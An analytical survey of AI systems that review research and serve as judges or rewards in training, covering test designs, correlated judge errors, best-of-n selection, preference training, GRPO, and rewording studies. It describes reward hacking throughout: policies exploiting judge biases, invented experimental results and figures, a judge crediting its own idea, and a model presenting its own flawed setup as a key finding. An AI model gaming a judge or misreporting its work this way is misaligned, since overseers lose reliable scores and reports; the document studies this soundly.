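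A planted-error test measures *missed flaws*, which are real flaws that the agent does not mention, but not *wrong criticism*, which is when the agent reports a flaw that the work does not have. An agent that listed fifty possible problems for every paper would find many of the planted errors but be nearly useless. A developer therefore also needs to know what the agent writes about the unaltered papers.

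Hamroun made that comparison and interprets the 75.6% rate of harsh verdicts on published articles as low specificity, meaning that the models object to sound work. This is only partly convincing, because articles that pass review can still have serious problems, as SCORE's many failed replications suggest. Some of the requests for major revision may have been justified, and an expert would have to check the individual criticisms to determine which ones.

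Planted errors are also easier to find than many natural ones. When someone alters one sentence, the rest of the paper still contains the evidence against it. A natural mistake, such as a badly chosen control group, can affect the whole paper without contradicting anything in it.

*Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) includes a very small test on natural errors in papers on microbes and cancer. A human expert had found four errors in how the papers presented their results: a miscalculated percentage, two incorrect Venn diagrams and a wrong label in a table. Of these, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each found only the miscalculated percentage, and the other models found none. But GPT-5 found three errors that the expert had missed, Gemini 2.5 Pro found two, and GPT-5 Nano found one. If the expert's list had been the answer key,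 GPT-5 would have scored one out of four, with no credit for the three errors the expert missed. These models are now more than a year old, so their rates are weak evidence about current models, but an expert's list can still be an incomplete answer key.

For training, the most dangerous mistake is probably *wrong credit*, where the judge rewards a merit that the work does not have. A policy can earn wrong credit by writing sentences designed to get it, as in the earlier example of a plan that promises to control for all confounders without saying how. Among the planted errors above, only the exaggerated claim comes close to testing for this. Most planted-error tests check whether the agent objects to something false, but not whether it would have raised the score for it.

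### Comparing whole reviews

In a blind comparison, a judge reads two reviews of the same paper without knowing who wrote them and picks the better one. King and Worthington (2026) ran such a comparison in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, using unusually good human reviews. These came from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays experts to comment on drafts before journal submission. It asks reviewers to read the whole paper, write at least one and a half to two pages, and help the author revise. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated their review's quality as high or very high.

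The sample consisted of 124 papers with 134 human reviews. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each paper twice. In one condition it had the anonymised manuscript and the same guidelines as the human reviewers, with no tools. In the other it had a custom prompt and could search the web, which it did about 12 times per review. GPT-5.5, a model from a different company, then judged the reviews. It first listed the topics relevant to each paper, so that a paper without figures would not be judged on its figures, and used the same list for both reviews.

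The AI reviews beat the human reviews by wide margins on every criterion. They contained no fabricated sources and made incorrect claims at about a third of the human rate. Former journal editors judged a sample of the pairs and also preferred the AI reviews in the large majority of cases (Dolan, 2026, *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*).

King and Worthington addressed two objections to AI judges. A language model may prefer text written by another language model, so they also had the human reviews rewritten in the AI's style. A fluent review may seem better than it is, especially when the judge sees only the reviews, as GPT-5.5 did for one of its rankings, so they checked the claims in each review against the manuscript. Together with the editors' preferences, these checks make it unlikely that style alone explains the result.

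Other comparisons have been less one-sided. King and Worthington cite one of 119 BMJ Open articles, in which human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. They cite another of 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal, in which two editors rated AI reviews higher on five of seven criteria. Differences in the models, instructions and human reviewers could explain much of the variation in results.

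None of these comparisons tests a score. The rapidPeer guidelines told reviewers not to concentrate on whether a paper met the standard of a particular journal, and King and Worthington did not measure whether authors who followed the AI's advice ended up with better papers. Turner (2026), in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*, reads the result as a limited demonstration that AI can do the reviewers' job of improving papers, and would leave decisions on publication to an accountable editor with trusted human reviewers. A developer should make the same distinction between commenting on papers and judging them, because an agent can write excellent comments on two papers and still give the higher score to the worse one.

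### Why eight reviewers can be worth three

Five weeks after King and Worthington's paper, *Second Opinions or Echoes?* (Mueller et al., 2026) reported a much less favourable result. Mueller and colleagues tested panels of up to eight language models from different families on 1,404 submissions to six machine-learning conferences. They compared the models with the human record at four stages: the independent reviews, the authors' rebuttal, the discussion, and the area chair's decision.

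Individually, the models agreed with human reviewers' scores about as closely as other humans did. But all eight combined scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers, and their pooled reviews missed 33–47% of the weaknesses that humans had raised.

The reason is that the models tend to make the same mistakes. Their scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as those of human reviewers. If each of *n* reviewers has an error with variance *σ*², and any two reviewers' errors have correlation *ρ*, the variance of their average error is

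*σ*² [ *ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*n* ]

Only the second term shrinks as reviewers join the panel. Suppose each model is as accurate as one person and people's errors are independent. Eight models together are then as accurate as 2.4 to 3.0 people if *ρ* is between about 0.24 and 0.33. With those values, even an unlimited number of models would be only as accurate as about three to four people. People's errors are somewhat correlated too, so the true correlation among the models is probably higher.

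After the models on the panel read each other's reviews, their ratings moved closer together but no closer to the human assessments, according to Newsroom America's *When eight AI reviewers agree on the wrong answer* (2026). Mueller and colleagues tried six remedies, including diversifying the models, pointing out missed weaknesses and discouraging conformity. None both restored independent judgement and improved the panel's scores.

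In a further experiment, nine models acted as area chairs. All nine disagreed with the conference's decision on 11.2% of papers when they read AI reviews, and on 5.8% when they read the human reviews. After reading AI reviews, all nine accepted one paper that the conference had rejected, though most rejected it after reading the human reviews. The comparison somewhat favours the human reviews, because the conference had used them to make its decisions.

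The two papers' results are compatible. King and Worthington compared one AI review with one human review, and a single model also did well in Mueller and colleagues' test. The weakness appears when a panel's members must correct each other. The papers also define success differently. As Newsroom America points out, *Second Opinions or Echoes?* measures agreement with recorded human judgements and gives no credit for concerns that only the AI reviewers raised.

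Suppose human reviewers find ten weaknesses in a paper, and the models find six of those and eight other real ones. An editor would probably prefer the models' reviews, but *Second Opinions or Echoes?* would count the models as missing 40% of the weaknesses the humans found. Some of the criticisms the models missed may also have been wrong. If human reviewers at conferences make at least as many incorrect claims as those at rapidPeer, a good agent should leave out some of their criticisms.

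For training, the correlated scoring errors matter more than the quality of the comments, since the policy learns from the score. These errors also make it less useful to compare the training judge with a *reference panel*, several stronger judges that play no part in training. Disagreement still shows that something is wrong, but the judges may agree because they are all making the same mistake, even when they come from different companies.

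### Models judging their own work

A judge may also favour its own work. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports on a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, which found that greater capability did not reduce this preference and could strengthen it.

One possible reason is that a model misses the same flaws when it judges a text as when it writes one. Current models do leave flaws in their work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI tested six of them on real tasks from its staff's work, and that none met its standard for employees. In an earlier round of the same project, described in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures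 as a key finding about the models' abilities. A model that doesn't recognise such a flaw while writing up an experiment could easily overlook it when reviewing the write-up.

The risk that the judge favors its own work is probably greatest when the judge and the policy start as the same model, as they did in Goel and colleagues' training run. Tests on human papers can't reveal this bias, because the judge wrote none of them. A developer would have to mix the policy's papers with human ones of known quality and see which the judge rates higher.

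### Ordinary papers and optimised ones

Even a judge that agrees almost perfectly with experts on ordinary papers can fail in training. Suppose that the quality of human papers has a standard deviation of one point and that the judge measures it exactly, with one exception. It adds two points whenever a paper states that its conclusions hold under every reasonable alternative analysis, whether or not anyone ran those analyses. If 1% of human papers contain such a sentence, regardless of their quality, the correlation between score and quality is

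1 / √(1 + 2² × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 0.98

This is far better than any real review agent, and a developer who saw it would probably start training. But the sentence takes no effort to write and raises the score as much as improving the research by two standard deviations. Training makes the sentence more common until every paper has it, by which point the average score has risen by nearly two points without any improvement in the science.

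Repeating the correlation test on the policy's new papers wouldn't reveal the problem. Once every paper receives the same bonus, the bonus no longer affects their order, and the judge's scores correlate perfectly with quality. The developer would have to compare the scores themselves with experts' scores for the same papers, which would show that the judge now scores each paper two points too high.

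The test before training fails because it weights each error by how often it occurs in papers that people wrote for human readers. Training favours whatever raises the score most easily, even if it was rare at first. Real review agents have such weaknesses. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) reports that having a language model rewrite a paper could significantly raise its scores from AI reviewers. Clanuwat's system agreed well with human scores and was good at finding planted errors, but it remained vulnerable to manipulation.

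A good result on the earlier tests still matters, because a judge that can't rank ordinary papers is unlikely to rank optimised ones well. But it doesn't show how long the judge will remain useful. In Goel and colleagues' run, the training judge and the stronger model diverged only well into training, when the policy was writing plans that no test set from before training could have contained.

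## Using reviews to select and train

Developers use a review agent's scores in four main ways. They can have the policy write several drafts and keep the one with the highest score, or have a model keep revising one draft as long as its score rises. They can also train the policy, either on pairs of better and worse drafts or by reinforcement learning on the scores. These methods are listed roughly in order of increasing optimisation pressure, meaning how strongly a procedure pushes towards high scores. More pressure produces better research if the scores are accurate, but if they aren't, it also produces more drafts that the review agent mistakenly scores highly.

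Suppose a policy writes four plans for one research goal, and a judge with a ten-item rubric gives them 0.4, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8. Selection keeps the 0.8 plan and discards the rest. A revision loop might try to revise that plan to score 0.9. Training on pairs makes the 0.8 plan more likely and the 0.4 plan less likely, while reinforcement learning adjusts the probability of all four.

### Keeping the best of several drafts

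In best-of-*n* sampling, the policy writes *n* drafts *y*₁, …, *y*ₙ for a task *x*, and the developer keeps the one with the highest reward:

selected draft = arg maxᵢ *r*(*x*, *y*ᵢ)

The policy's parameters stay the same, so nothing carries over to the next task, and the method can only find drafts the policy could already write. It can still select strongly for high scores. With *n* = 100, the winner is typically in the top 1% of the policy's drafts by score.

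A draft can get the top score because it is good or because the judge errs in its favour. Suppose that, in the earlier split *r* = *q* + *e*, *q* and *e* vary independently between drafts, each with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of one point. The highest-scoring of 100 drafts then scores about 3.5 points above an average draft. About half of that lead comes from better quality, and the other half from error in the draft's favour.

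Weng, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *CycleResearcher*, tried this with an early model that writes whole machine-learning papers. Their review agent, CycleReviewer, scores papers from 1 to 10. The average score it gave rose from 5.36 for single drafts to 7.02 for the best of 100, above the 5.69 it gave to accepted conference papers written by people. Three experts in natural language processing then reviewed some of the selected papers under ICLR's guidelines, with author information removed. Each read ten of these papers and ten by the AI Scientist.

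| Papers | Average score from CycleReviewer | Average score from people |
|---|---|---|
| CycleResearcher, single drafts | 5.36 | not measured |
| CycleResearcher, best of 100 | 7.02 | 4.8 |
| AI Scientist | 4.31 | 3.6 |
| Human preprints | 5.24 | not measured |
| Human submissions to ICLR 2024 | not reported | 5.5 |
| Human papers accepted by conferences | 5.69 | 6.4 |

For the human papers, the scores in the last column come from ICLR's own reviewers, not from the three experts.

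The experts scored the selected papers 2.2 points lower than CycleReviewer did. Stricter scoring may explain 0.7 points of that gap, since the experts also scored the AI Scientist's papers 0.7 points lower. The remaining 1.5 points are almost as much as the 1.66 points that selection had added. If single drafts would have shown the same 0.7-point gap, most of the gain from choosing among 100 drafts was error. This estimate is rough because the experts read few papers and did not review unselected drafts for comparison.

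### Revising in a loop

A revision loop repeats the selection step on one document. The reviewer scores the current version *y*ₜ and lists its weaknesses, a rewriter produces a new version *y*′, and the reviewer scores that. In the simplest form,

*y*ₜ₊₁ = *y*′ if *S*(*y*′) > *S*(*y*ₜ), and *y*ₜ otherwise

where *S* is the reviewer's score. Each round starts from the best version so far, so small gains add up, and the result can score higher than anything the model would have written in one attempt. The written criticisms also tell the rewriter what the reviewer dislikes. This saves a lot of searching, but the rewriter will follow a wrong criticism as readily as a right one.

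When the same reviewer guides a paper's revisions and scores the result, a higher final score is weak evidence that the paper improved. *AppliedScientist* (2026) therefore keeps some reviews for evaluation and never shows them to the model that revises. A fresh AI review of each version guides the next, up to a fifth version. A separate system, Stanford Reviewer, also scores the saved versions from runs that began with human reviews. On ICLR papers, the guiding reviewer's scores correlated better with average human ratings when it ran on DeepSeek V4 Flash (0.571) than when it ran on MiniMax M2.7 (0.48).

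In *APRES*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a loop whose score is meant to predict citations. They first searched for a rubric. One language model proposed a list of criteria, and another scored every paper on each of them. A negative binomial regression, a statistical model for counts that vary widely, then predicted each paper's citations from these scores. The researchers kept the rubric with the smallest prediction error and had it revised. They used 26,707 papers from recent ICLR and NeurIPS conferences and predicted the number of citations that the search engine Semantic Scholar classes as influential. One rubric from the search has more than 60 items.

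With the best rubrics, the predictions were off by just under 2 citations per paper on average. The error was about 2.65 for the better of two methods that used numerical representations of the text, and nearly 5 for a model that used human reviewers' scores. But the average paper in the data had only 2.07 influential citations, so if the test papers were typical, always predicting zero would have given an error of about 2.07, almost as low as the error with the best rubrics. Zhao and colleagues also report an error of 5.3 for always guessing the average, which is hard to reconcile with an average of 2.07, because the error could then be at most 4.14.

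In the second stage, the rewriter replaces selected passages for up to 120 rounds to raise the paper's average score on the rubric. The software blocks edits to the results tables, and the prompt tells the model not to change the findings, although Zhao and colleagues warn that it may still have altered a technical description. With OpenAI's o3 as the language model, the average score rose by 3.33 for borderline papers, 2.98 for clearly rejected ones and 1.67 for clearly accepted ones. Without the rubric to guide the rewriter, the score for borderline papers rose by only 1.24. This comparison favours the full system because the rubric that guided its edits was also used to score the papers.

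Zhao and colleagues also had people compare 364 revised papers with the originals without knowing which was which. The judges were researchers and engineers who had a relevant PhD or were working towards one. Three people judged each pair, and the majority preferred the revision for 287 papers, or 79%. If each vote counts separately, the share is 74%. The published confidence interval, 70.1% to 79.0%, fits the 74% figure rather than the 79% figure.

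This is good evidence that the loop improved the writing, but not that it improved the science, because both versions reported the same experiments. The rubric also covers data quality and the strength of the baselines, which rewording can't change. Any rise in those scores would be an error by the judge, unless these strengths were described so badly in the original version that the judge missed them.

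### Training on preferred and rejected drafts

Selection and revision improve one document at a time and require running the judge on each one. Preference training instead changes the policy, so its later drafts score higher without any search. The judge ranks drafts written for the same task, and training makes the preferred draft *y*⁺ more likely relative to the rejected draft *y*⁻.

Weng and colleagues trained CycleResearcher in this way in 2024. They first built CycleReviewer by training Mistral-Large-2, an open model with 123 billion parameters, on the reviews of 4,189 papers from ICLR 2024. CycleReviewer simulates several reviewers, from the harshest to the most generous, and then a senior reviewer who makes the decision. The reward is the average of the simulated reviewers' overall scores. On test papers, CycleReviewer's score differed from the average of the human reviewers' scores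 by 0.92 points, compared with 1.16 for a single human reviewer. This comparison favors CycleReviewer, because an averaged score is less affected by personal opinion than one person's score. CycleReviewer matched the conference's decision on 74% of papers, compared with 75% for individual reviewers.

Weng and colleagues first trained CycleResearcher to imitate 12,696 published machine-learning papers. The model receives a list of references with their abstracts, then alternates between outlining a section and writing it. For the preference training, they took the reference lists of 4,152 recent preprints and had the model write three drafts from each. CycleReviewer scored the drafts, and the highest- and lowest-scoring ones became a training pair. The updated model then wrote new drafts for the next round. Each round used a third of the data to reduce overfitting.

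The loss function, which training tries to make small, combines a method called SimPO (simple preference optimisation) with an imitation term:

*L* = −log *σ*( (*β*/|*y*⁺|) log *π*(*y*⁺|*x*) − (*β*/|*y*⁻|) log *π*(*y*⁻|*x*) − *γ* ) − *λ* log *π*(*y*⁺|*x*)

Here *π*(*y*|*x*) is the probability that the policy writes draft *y* for task *x*, |*y*| is the draft's length in tokens, and *σ* is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Dividing the log-probability by length stops a long draft from counting as unlikely just because it is long. The constant *β* sets the scale, and *γ* is the margin by which the preferred draft should lead. With *β* = 2 and *γ* = 0.5, a lead of 0.1 in average log-probability per token makes the first term 0.85, and a lead of 0.4 lowers it to 0.55.

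The first term can shrink even if both drafts become less likely, as long as the rejected draft's probability falls faster. The second term, weighted by *λ*, prevents this by rewarding the policy for giving the preferred draft a high probability, regardless of the rejected draft's. When Weng and colleagues left out the second term, the papers became repetitive and the average score fell from 5.36 to 4.91.

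This formula doesn't include the judge's scores, so a pair scored 8 and 4 has the same influence as a pair scored 5.3 and 5.2, even though chance could easily have decided the order of the second pair.

Weng and colleagues state that they had CycleResearcher invent its experimental results to speed up training. CycleReviewer could not check these results, so the reward could not depend on whether they were true. If reporting a larger improvement over earlier methods raised a paper's score, CycleResearcher could increase its reward by inventing a larger number.

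CycleResearcher's average score of 5.36 comes from its smallest version, which has 12 billion parameters. The score lies between CycleReviewer's averages for human preprints (5.24) and accepted papers (5.69). Most of that performance came from imitation, since the model scored 5.12 before preference training. Preference training added 0.24 points, much less than the 1.66 gained by choosing among 100 drafts. A short training run can therefore apply less optimization pressure than selecting from many drafts. The version with 123 billion parameters scored lower, at 5.15.

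All these scores come from CycleReviewer, which also supplied the reward. To test whether the policy had exploited it, Weng and colleagues trained a second judge on the reviews they had set aside for testing. The second judge gave the papers an average score of 5.29, only 0.07 lower than CycleReviewer's. Weng and colleagues conclude that the policy had learned research skills rather than the quirks of one judge.

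The test does support part of this conclusion. Because the two judges learned from different papers, the test could have detected a policy that exploited chance patterns in CycleReviewer's training data, such as a phrase that happened to appear in several highly rated papers. The small drop suggests little exploitation of that kind.

But the test can't detect errors that both judges share. Both started from Mistral-Large-2, were trained on reviews from the same conference and year, and processed only text. If Mistral-Large-2 overrates confident prose, or if ICLR's reviewers are too easily impressed by large gains, both judges probably have the same bias. They certainly share at least one weakness, because the second judge also gave nearly average scores to papers whose experiments were never run. A judge from another model family would have been a better test. The three human experts were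 a better test still, and they scored the best-of-100 papers much lower.

Weng and colleagues list reward hacking as a limitation and warn that the policy might repeat superficial patterns that CycleReviewer rewards. In *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025), a different review model rated CycleResearcher's public papers below those of a newer system, although the newer system's developers made that comparison. *MLReplicate* (2026) tested six systems and found that CycleResearcher's papers needed the most correction before evaluation, with problems including incomplete references and inconsistent formatting.

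### Reinforcement learning on groups of attempts

CycleResearcher learned from two drafts out of three and ignored the size of the difference between them. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used form of reinforcement learning for language models, uses every attempt's score and returns to the judge throughout training. For each task, the policy writes a group of *G* attempts, and the judge gives them rewards *r*₁, …, *r*_G. Each attempt's advantage is its reward relative to the rest of the group:

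*Â*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean(*r*)) / std(*r*)

The four plans from the start of this section scored 0.4, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8. Their mean is 0.55 and their standard deviation is 0.15, so their advantages are −1.00, −0.33, −0.33 and +1.67. Training makes the last plan more likely and the other three less likely, the first most of all. It does so by maximising the average over tasks of

(1/*G*) Σᵢ min( *ρ*ᵢ*Â*ᵢ, clip(*ρ*ᵢ, 1 − *ε*, 1 + *ε*) *Â*ᵢ ) − *β* *D*(*π* ‖ *π*₀)

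The ratio *ρ*ᵢ is the probability of attempt *i* under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated it. With *ε* = 0.2, a good plan stops contributing to the update once it is 1.2 times as likely as before, which prevents sudden jumps in the policy. The last term, the KL penalty, grows as the policy *π* moves away from a reference model *π*₀, usually the model from before training. It limits how far the policy can move over the whole run, and here *β* sets its strength.

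Dividing by the standard deviation can turn a small lead into a large advantage. Suppose that seven of eight plans score 0.7 and the eighth scores 0.8. The eighth plan leads by only one rubric item, but its advantage is +2.65. If the judge was wrong about that item, the plan still gets a larger advantage than the best plan in the previous example got for a real lead of three items. If all eight plans score the same, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that goal.

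### Training on rubrics from published papers

Goel and colleagues used GRPO with groups of eight plans. Their judge, the frozen copy of the policy described earlier, did more than look for the ten rubric items. For each item, it checked the relevant part of the plan against seven general guidelines. The plan had to

- meet everything the item asked for,
- give specific details,
- have no overlooked flaws,
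- justify its choices,
- avoid unnecessary cost and effort,
- raise no ethical problems, and
- stay consistent with itself.

An item counted as satisfied only if the judge found no violation. The second guideline rules out claims to handle something without saying how, such as the earlier promise to control for all confounders. The reward was

*r* = (satisfied items / all items) − (1 if the plan broke the format rules, otherwise 0)

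The main format rule limited the final plan to 750 words, but the policy could reason at any length before writing it. In early runs without the limit, plans grew much longer, because a longer plan is likely to touch on more items and LLM judges tend to favour length. The judge was also too lenient at first, so Goel and colleagues told it to list a plan's weaknesses before grading.

They tested these choices on a smaller policy with 4 billion parameters, using a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4, to grade the results. The full method raised the share of satisfied items from 12.0% to 29.7%, compared with 20.9% without the rubrics and 19.8% without the guidelines. Training the policy to imitate summaries of the papers' own solutions reduced the share to 3.4%, because the policy copied the summaries' style and began to miss explicit requirements.

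Removing the KL penalty also helped, since the share was only 23.3% when the penalty was kept. But the penalty also helps keep a policy from exploiting its judge. Goel and colleagues checked the plans for reward hacking and noticed none in this test.

The 70% preference for the trained model's plans came from 25 machine-learning experts who compared plans for 100 goals. Three experts judged each goal, spending 45 minutes per comparison, or 225 hours in total. When all three agreed, the trained model won 31 to 2. The experts' average rating rose from 7.31 to 7.89 out of 10. The trained model won most often on meeting the requirements (77%) and also won on soundness and expected outcomes (73% each). It lost on clarity (44%) and feasibility.

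The experts also rated 84% of the rubric items as necessary for a good plan. That is high for criteria that a language model extracted, but one or two items in a typical rubric still rewarded something a good plan might not need.

This is better evidence than CycleResearcher's simulated scores, because the experts did not contribute to the reward. However, they judged only the written plans, which nobody carried out.

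Goel and colleagues also broke down the late divergence between the training judge and Claude Sonnet 4 by guideline. On specificity, both judges' ratings improved until about step 140. After that, only the training judge's ratings kept improving. The plans had started to include superfluous details, which the training judge may have wrongly rewarded. On cost and effort, the training judge's ratings improved while Claude Sonnet 4's got worse. The experts' low marks for feasibility support Claude Sonnet 4's ratings. Stopping early therefore avoided the divergence in the overall score but not the one on cost and effort.

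Goel and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4's rubric scores to decide when to stop training. Yet when Claude Sonnet 4 had to pick the better of two plans, it agreed with the experts' majority choice only 50% of the time, no better than chance. GPT-5-Thinking agreed with the experts 75% of the time.

This matters most for the versions that Goel and colleagues trained on medical papers and on preprints from other fields, because no human experts judged those. A jury of three language models graded their plans against the rubrics and found relative improvements of 12–22% across these tests. But when the same jury models simply chose between two medical plans, GPT-5-Thinking preferred the trained model's plan in 61% of comparisons and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 69%, while Claude Sonnet 4 preferred it in only 28.5%. They split similarly on preprints. GPT-5-Thinking's better record with the machine-learning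 experts is a reason to trust it more, but that record may not carry over to medicine.

### Training on predicted citations

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, used a judge that predicts citations instead of checking a rubric. They built 720,341 pairs of arXiv papers from the same subfield and period, in which one paper led the other by at least 8 citations and at least 30%. They gave the judge only titles, abstracts and dates, and trained it with GRPO, using a reward of 1 for picking the more cited paper and 0 otherwise.

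The version later used as a reward had 4 billion parameters. Its accuracy rose from 58.1% to 77.3%. An answer counted as correct only if it was right with the papers in both orders. On preprints in biology, a field outside the training data, accuracy rose only from 53.1% to 56.3%.

The policy reads the title and abstract of a paper and proposes a follow-up idea, also as a title and abstract. It writes eight ideas, the judge compares all 28 pairs, and each idea's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins:

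*r*ᵢ = (wins of idea *i*) / (*G* − 1)

With this formula, the rewards in every group average exactly 0.5. A developer therefore can't use the average reward to tell whether the ideas are improving, even by the judge's own standard, and needs a separate comparison with the original model.

In that comparison, the trained model with 30 billion parameters beat its starting version in 81.5% of 200 cases. GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro decided each case by majority vote, and Tong and colleagues report no human evaluation. Like the training judge, the three models predicted which of the two texts would have more citations. The result shows that the policy learned to write abstracts that language models predict will be popular, including models other than the small judge it trained against.

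It is less clear whether the ideas are better. Tong and colleagues defend their evaluators by pointing out that the majority vote picked the more cited paper in 84.4% of real pairs. But unlike most real abstracts, which describe completed work, a proposed idea can include findings from experiments that nobody has run. In one of their printed examples, the untrained model wrote an abstract claiming to demonstrate improvements in logical reasoning and code generation. An evaluator that accepts such claims as true will prefer ideas with bolder claims.

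A control run suggests that citations explain only part of the gain. When Tong and colleagues used the judge from before its citation training, the resulting policy still beat its starting version in 73.0% of cases. An even contest would give 50%, so the control achieved 23 of the main run's 31.5 points above that level without any citation data. Much of what the policy learned may therefore be what language models generally prefer in an abstract. *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact* (2026) reports a gain from another impact-based reward, but three evaluator models judged that gain too, so it can't settle whether the improvement goes beyond what models prefer.

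Reading the outputs can reveal problems that a win rate does not show. *Debate as Reward* (2026), which also used reinforcement learning to improve research ideas, found many forms of reward hacking by examining what the model wrote during training. In one, the judge compared its own idea, not the policy's, with the reference abstract, found a good match and gave the policy full reward.

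## Raising the score by rewriting alone

A policy can earn a higher score by describing its research differently, without improving the research. Training can change both the writing and the research, so the final scores don't show how much of the gain came from wording. In 2026, several research groups isolated the effect of wording by rewriting finished papers without changing the experiments, then having the same AI reviewer score both versions. If a rewrite leaves the quality unchanged, any rise in the score is the reviewer's error.

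The test needs some care because clarity is part of quality, and a rewritten paper may deserve a slightly higher score. AI reviewers' scores also vary between readings, so some papers will score higher the second time even without edits. The rewrites discussed here are visible and look like ordinary editing, unlike the hidden instructions to AI reviewers that some authors have put in manuscripts and that most conferences forbid.

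### Changing only the abstract

In *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, Lin Li, Qi Zhang and colleagues (2026) reworded only the abstract, which is about 3.5% of a conference paper's text. Their main test used 80 rejected papers, half of them human-written submissions to ICLR 2025 and half AI-generated submissions to Agents4Science, a conference that allows AI authors. A language model reworded each abstract in three ways: keeping the meaning exactly, writing a new abstract from a summary of the paper, and exaggerating the contribution. For each approach, they usually tried 20 versions and kept the one the AI reviewer scored highest.

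The researchers then compared eight reviews of the original paper with eight of the reworded one. They counted a success if the average score rose by a statistically significant amount at the 5% level. Taking the best of the three approaches, about 38% of papers met this standard. Their scores rose by an average of 1.31 points out of 10 with Gemini 3 Flash as the reviewer and 0.88 with GPT 5.4 Mini.

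Those averages leave out the papers for which rewording failed. If those papers' scores didn't change, the average gain over all the papers would be about 0.38 × 1.31 = 0.5 points with Gemini and 0.3 with GPT. Some successes are also due to luck, since a rewording with no effect passes a 5% test about one time in 20, and the best of three passes up to 14% of the time. The observed 38% is well above that, so the effect is real, but it is smaller than the headline numbers.

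Writing a new abstract worked best. On 20 papers from the journal *Nature Communications*, it succeeded for four with Gemini and one with GPT. The GPT result is what chance would produce. These papers are about twice as long, so the abstract makes up a smaller share of what the reviewer reads.

A longer search can raise the score further. When the usual search failed on one paper with Gemini, Lin Li and colleagues used about 17 times as much computing and gained roughly another point. One paper is little evidence, but a training run tries far more than 20 versions of a sentence.

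### Rewriting the whole paper

Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, gave a language model a whole paper and an AI review of it, and asked for a version that would score higher. They used 60 ICLR 2026 papers, four sets of instructions, two rewriting models and three reviewer models. A single rewrite raised the score by an average of 0.45 points out of 10 across the 24 combinations of instructions and models.

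However, some of the rewrites in this experiment changed the science as well as the wording. Baumann and colleagues inspected five papers that had gained at least one point. Most of the changes were stylistic, such as more confident abstracts and longer statements of the contributions. But the rewriting model had also added a section of invented accuracy figures to one paper and a new theorem to another. Some of the average gain may therefore come from made-up evidence rather than wording.

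In *No Hidden Prompts Needed!*, Yang, Sha and colleagues (2026) set stricter limits on rewriting and searched harder for versions that scored well. Their system could rewrite the abstract, introduction, related work, discussion and conclusion. It could also rephrase the methods and the analysis of results, but it could not change any data, tables, figures, equations, proofs or numbers. It revised the presentation for up to eight rounds in response to the AI reviewer's comments, and kept a new version only if the reviews became more favourable. They tested the system on more than 500 recent preprints. On average across three reviewer models, 75.1% of papers gained at least one point, and the mean gain was 1.21 points.

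Luck can explain little of this gain, although keeping the best of eight versions favours lucky scores. Scores from repeated reviews of one paper had a standard deviation of at most 0.28, and each version's score was an average of three reviews. Picking the luckiest of eight equally good versions would therefore add only about 0.2 points, even if the final scores came from the same reviews that the system used to choose the winner.

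On a smaller set of papers, Yang and colleagues compared their system with simpler methods:

| Method | Mean gain, Claude Sonnet 4 as reviewer | Mean gain, Claude Sonnet 4.5 as reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| One rewrite of the whole paper, as in Baumann and colleagues' experiment | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Repeated rewording of the abstract | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| Repeated revision of the whole paper with a fixed list of edits | 0.90 | 0.55 |
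| The full system | 1.53 | 1.02 |

The third method used the same number of rounds and reviews as the full system, but it didn't choose edits to fit the reviewer's comments or discard versions that the reviewer scored lower. Adding both features roughly doubled the gain with one reviewer and raised it by 70% with the other.

Three people then compared 30 pairs of original and rewritten papers, without knowing which was which, to check whether the science had stayed the same. They rated five aspects of each pair from 0 (materially different) to 2 (the same). The experimental setup scored 1.93, but the conclusions and main claims scored only 0.97. By the researchers' own threshold, only 20 of the 30 pairs had the same scientific content. Yang and colleagues take this as confirmation that the science was unchanged, which seems too generous. The experiments were the same, but many of the rewritten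 papers drew different conclusions from them. If the new claims went further than the evidence, a careful reviewer should have lowered the score for soundness.

*Review Arcade* (Hatzel, Steindl and Strich, 2026) is the largest study and found the smallest effect. It used 984 papers from ACL Rolling Review, which handles submissions to the main conferences on language technology. A model reviewed and edited each paper ten times. When the instructions allowed only cosmetic edits, 36% of papers ended with a higher score and 22% with a lower one. Unlike the other studies, this one also had the model re-review the unedited papers ten times. Of those, 27% ended higher and 28% lower. Most of the rises would therefore probably have occurred without editing. With cosmetic edits, scores rose more often than they fell, while without edits they rose about as often as they fell.

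In another condition, the editing model was allowed to fabricate results. This helped less than cosmetic editing, with 36% of scores rising and 28% falling. The model mostly added descriptions of experiments nobody had run, and rarely improved the reported numbers. Hatzel and colleagues suggest that the additions contradicted other parts of the paper, or that the model's safety training discouraged bolder fabrication. Further training might weaken that effect of safety training if fabrication earned more reward.

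### Which wording moves the score

To find out which features matter, Ming Li, Chenguang Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, made 4,080 rewritten versions of 120 ICLR 2026 submissions, giving 4,200 manuscripts with the originals. The submissions ranged from very weak to very strong, with 20 from each of six bands of human scores. For most of the rewrites, they had two models push one of six features of the writing in opposite directions. One version might state the paper's novelty more assertively and the other more cautiously. Five AI reviewers scored the results.

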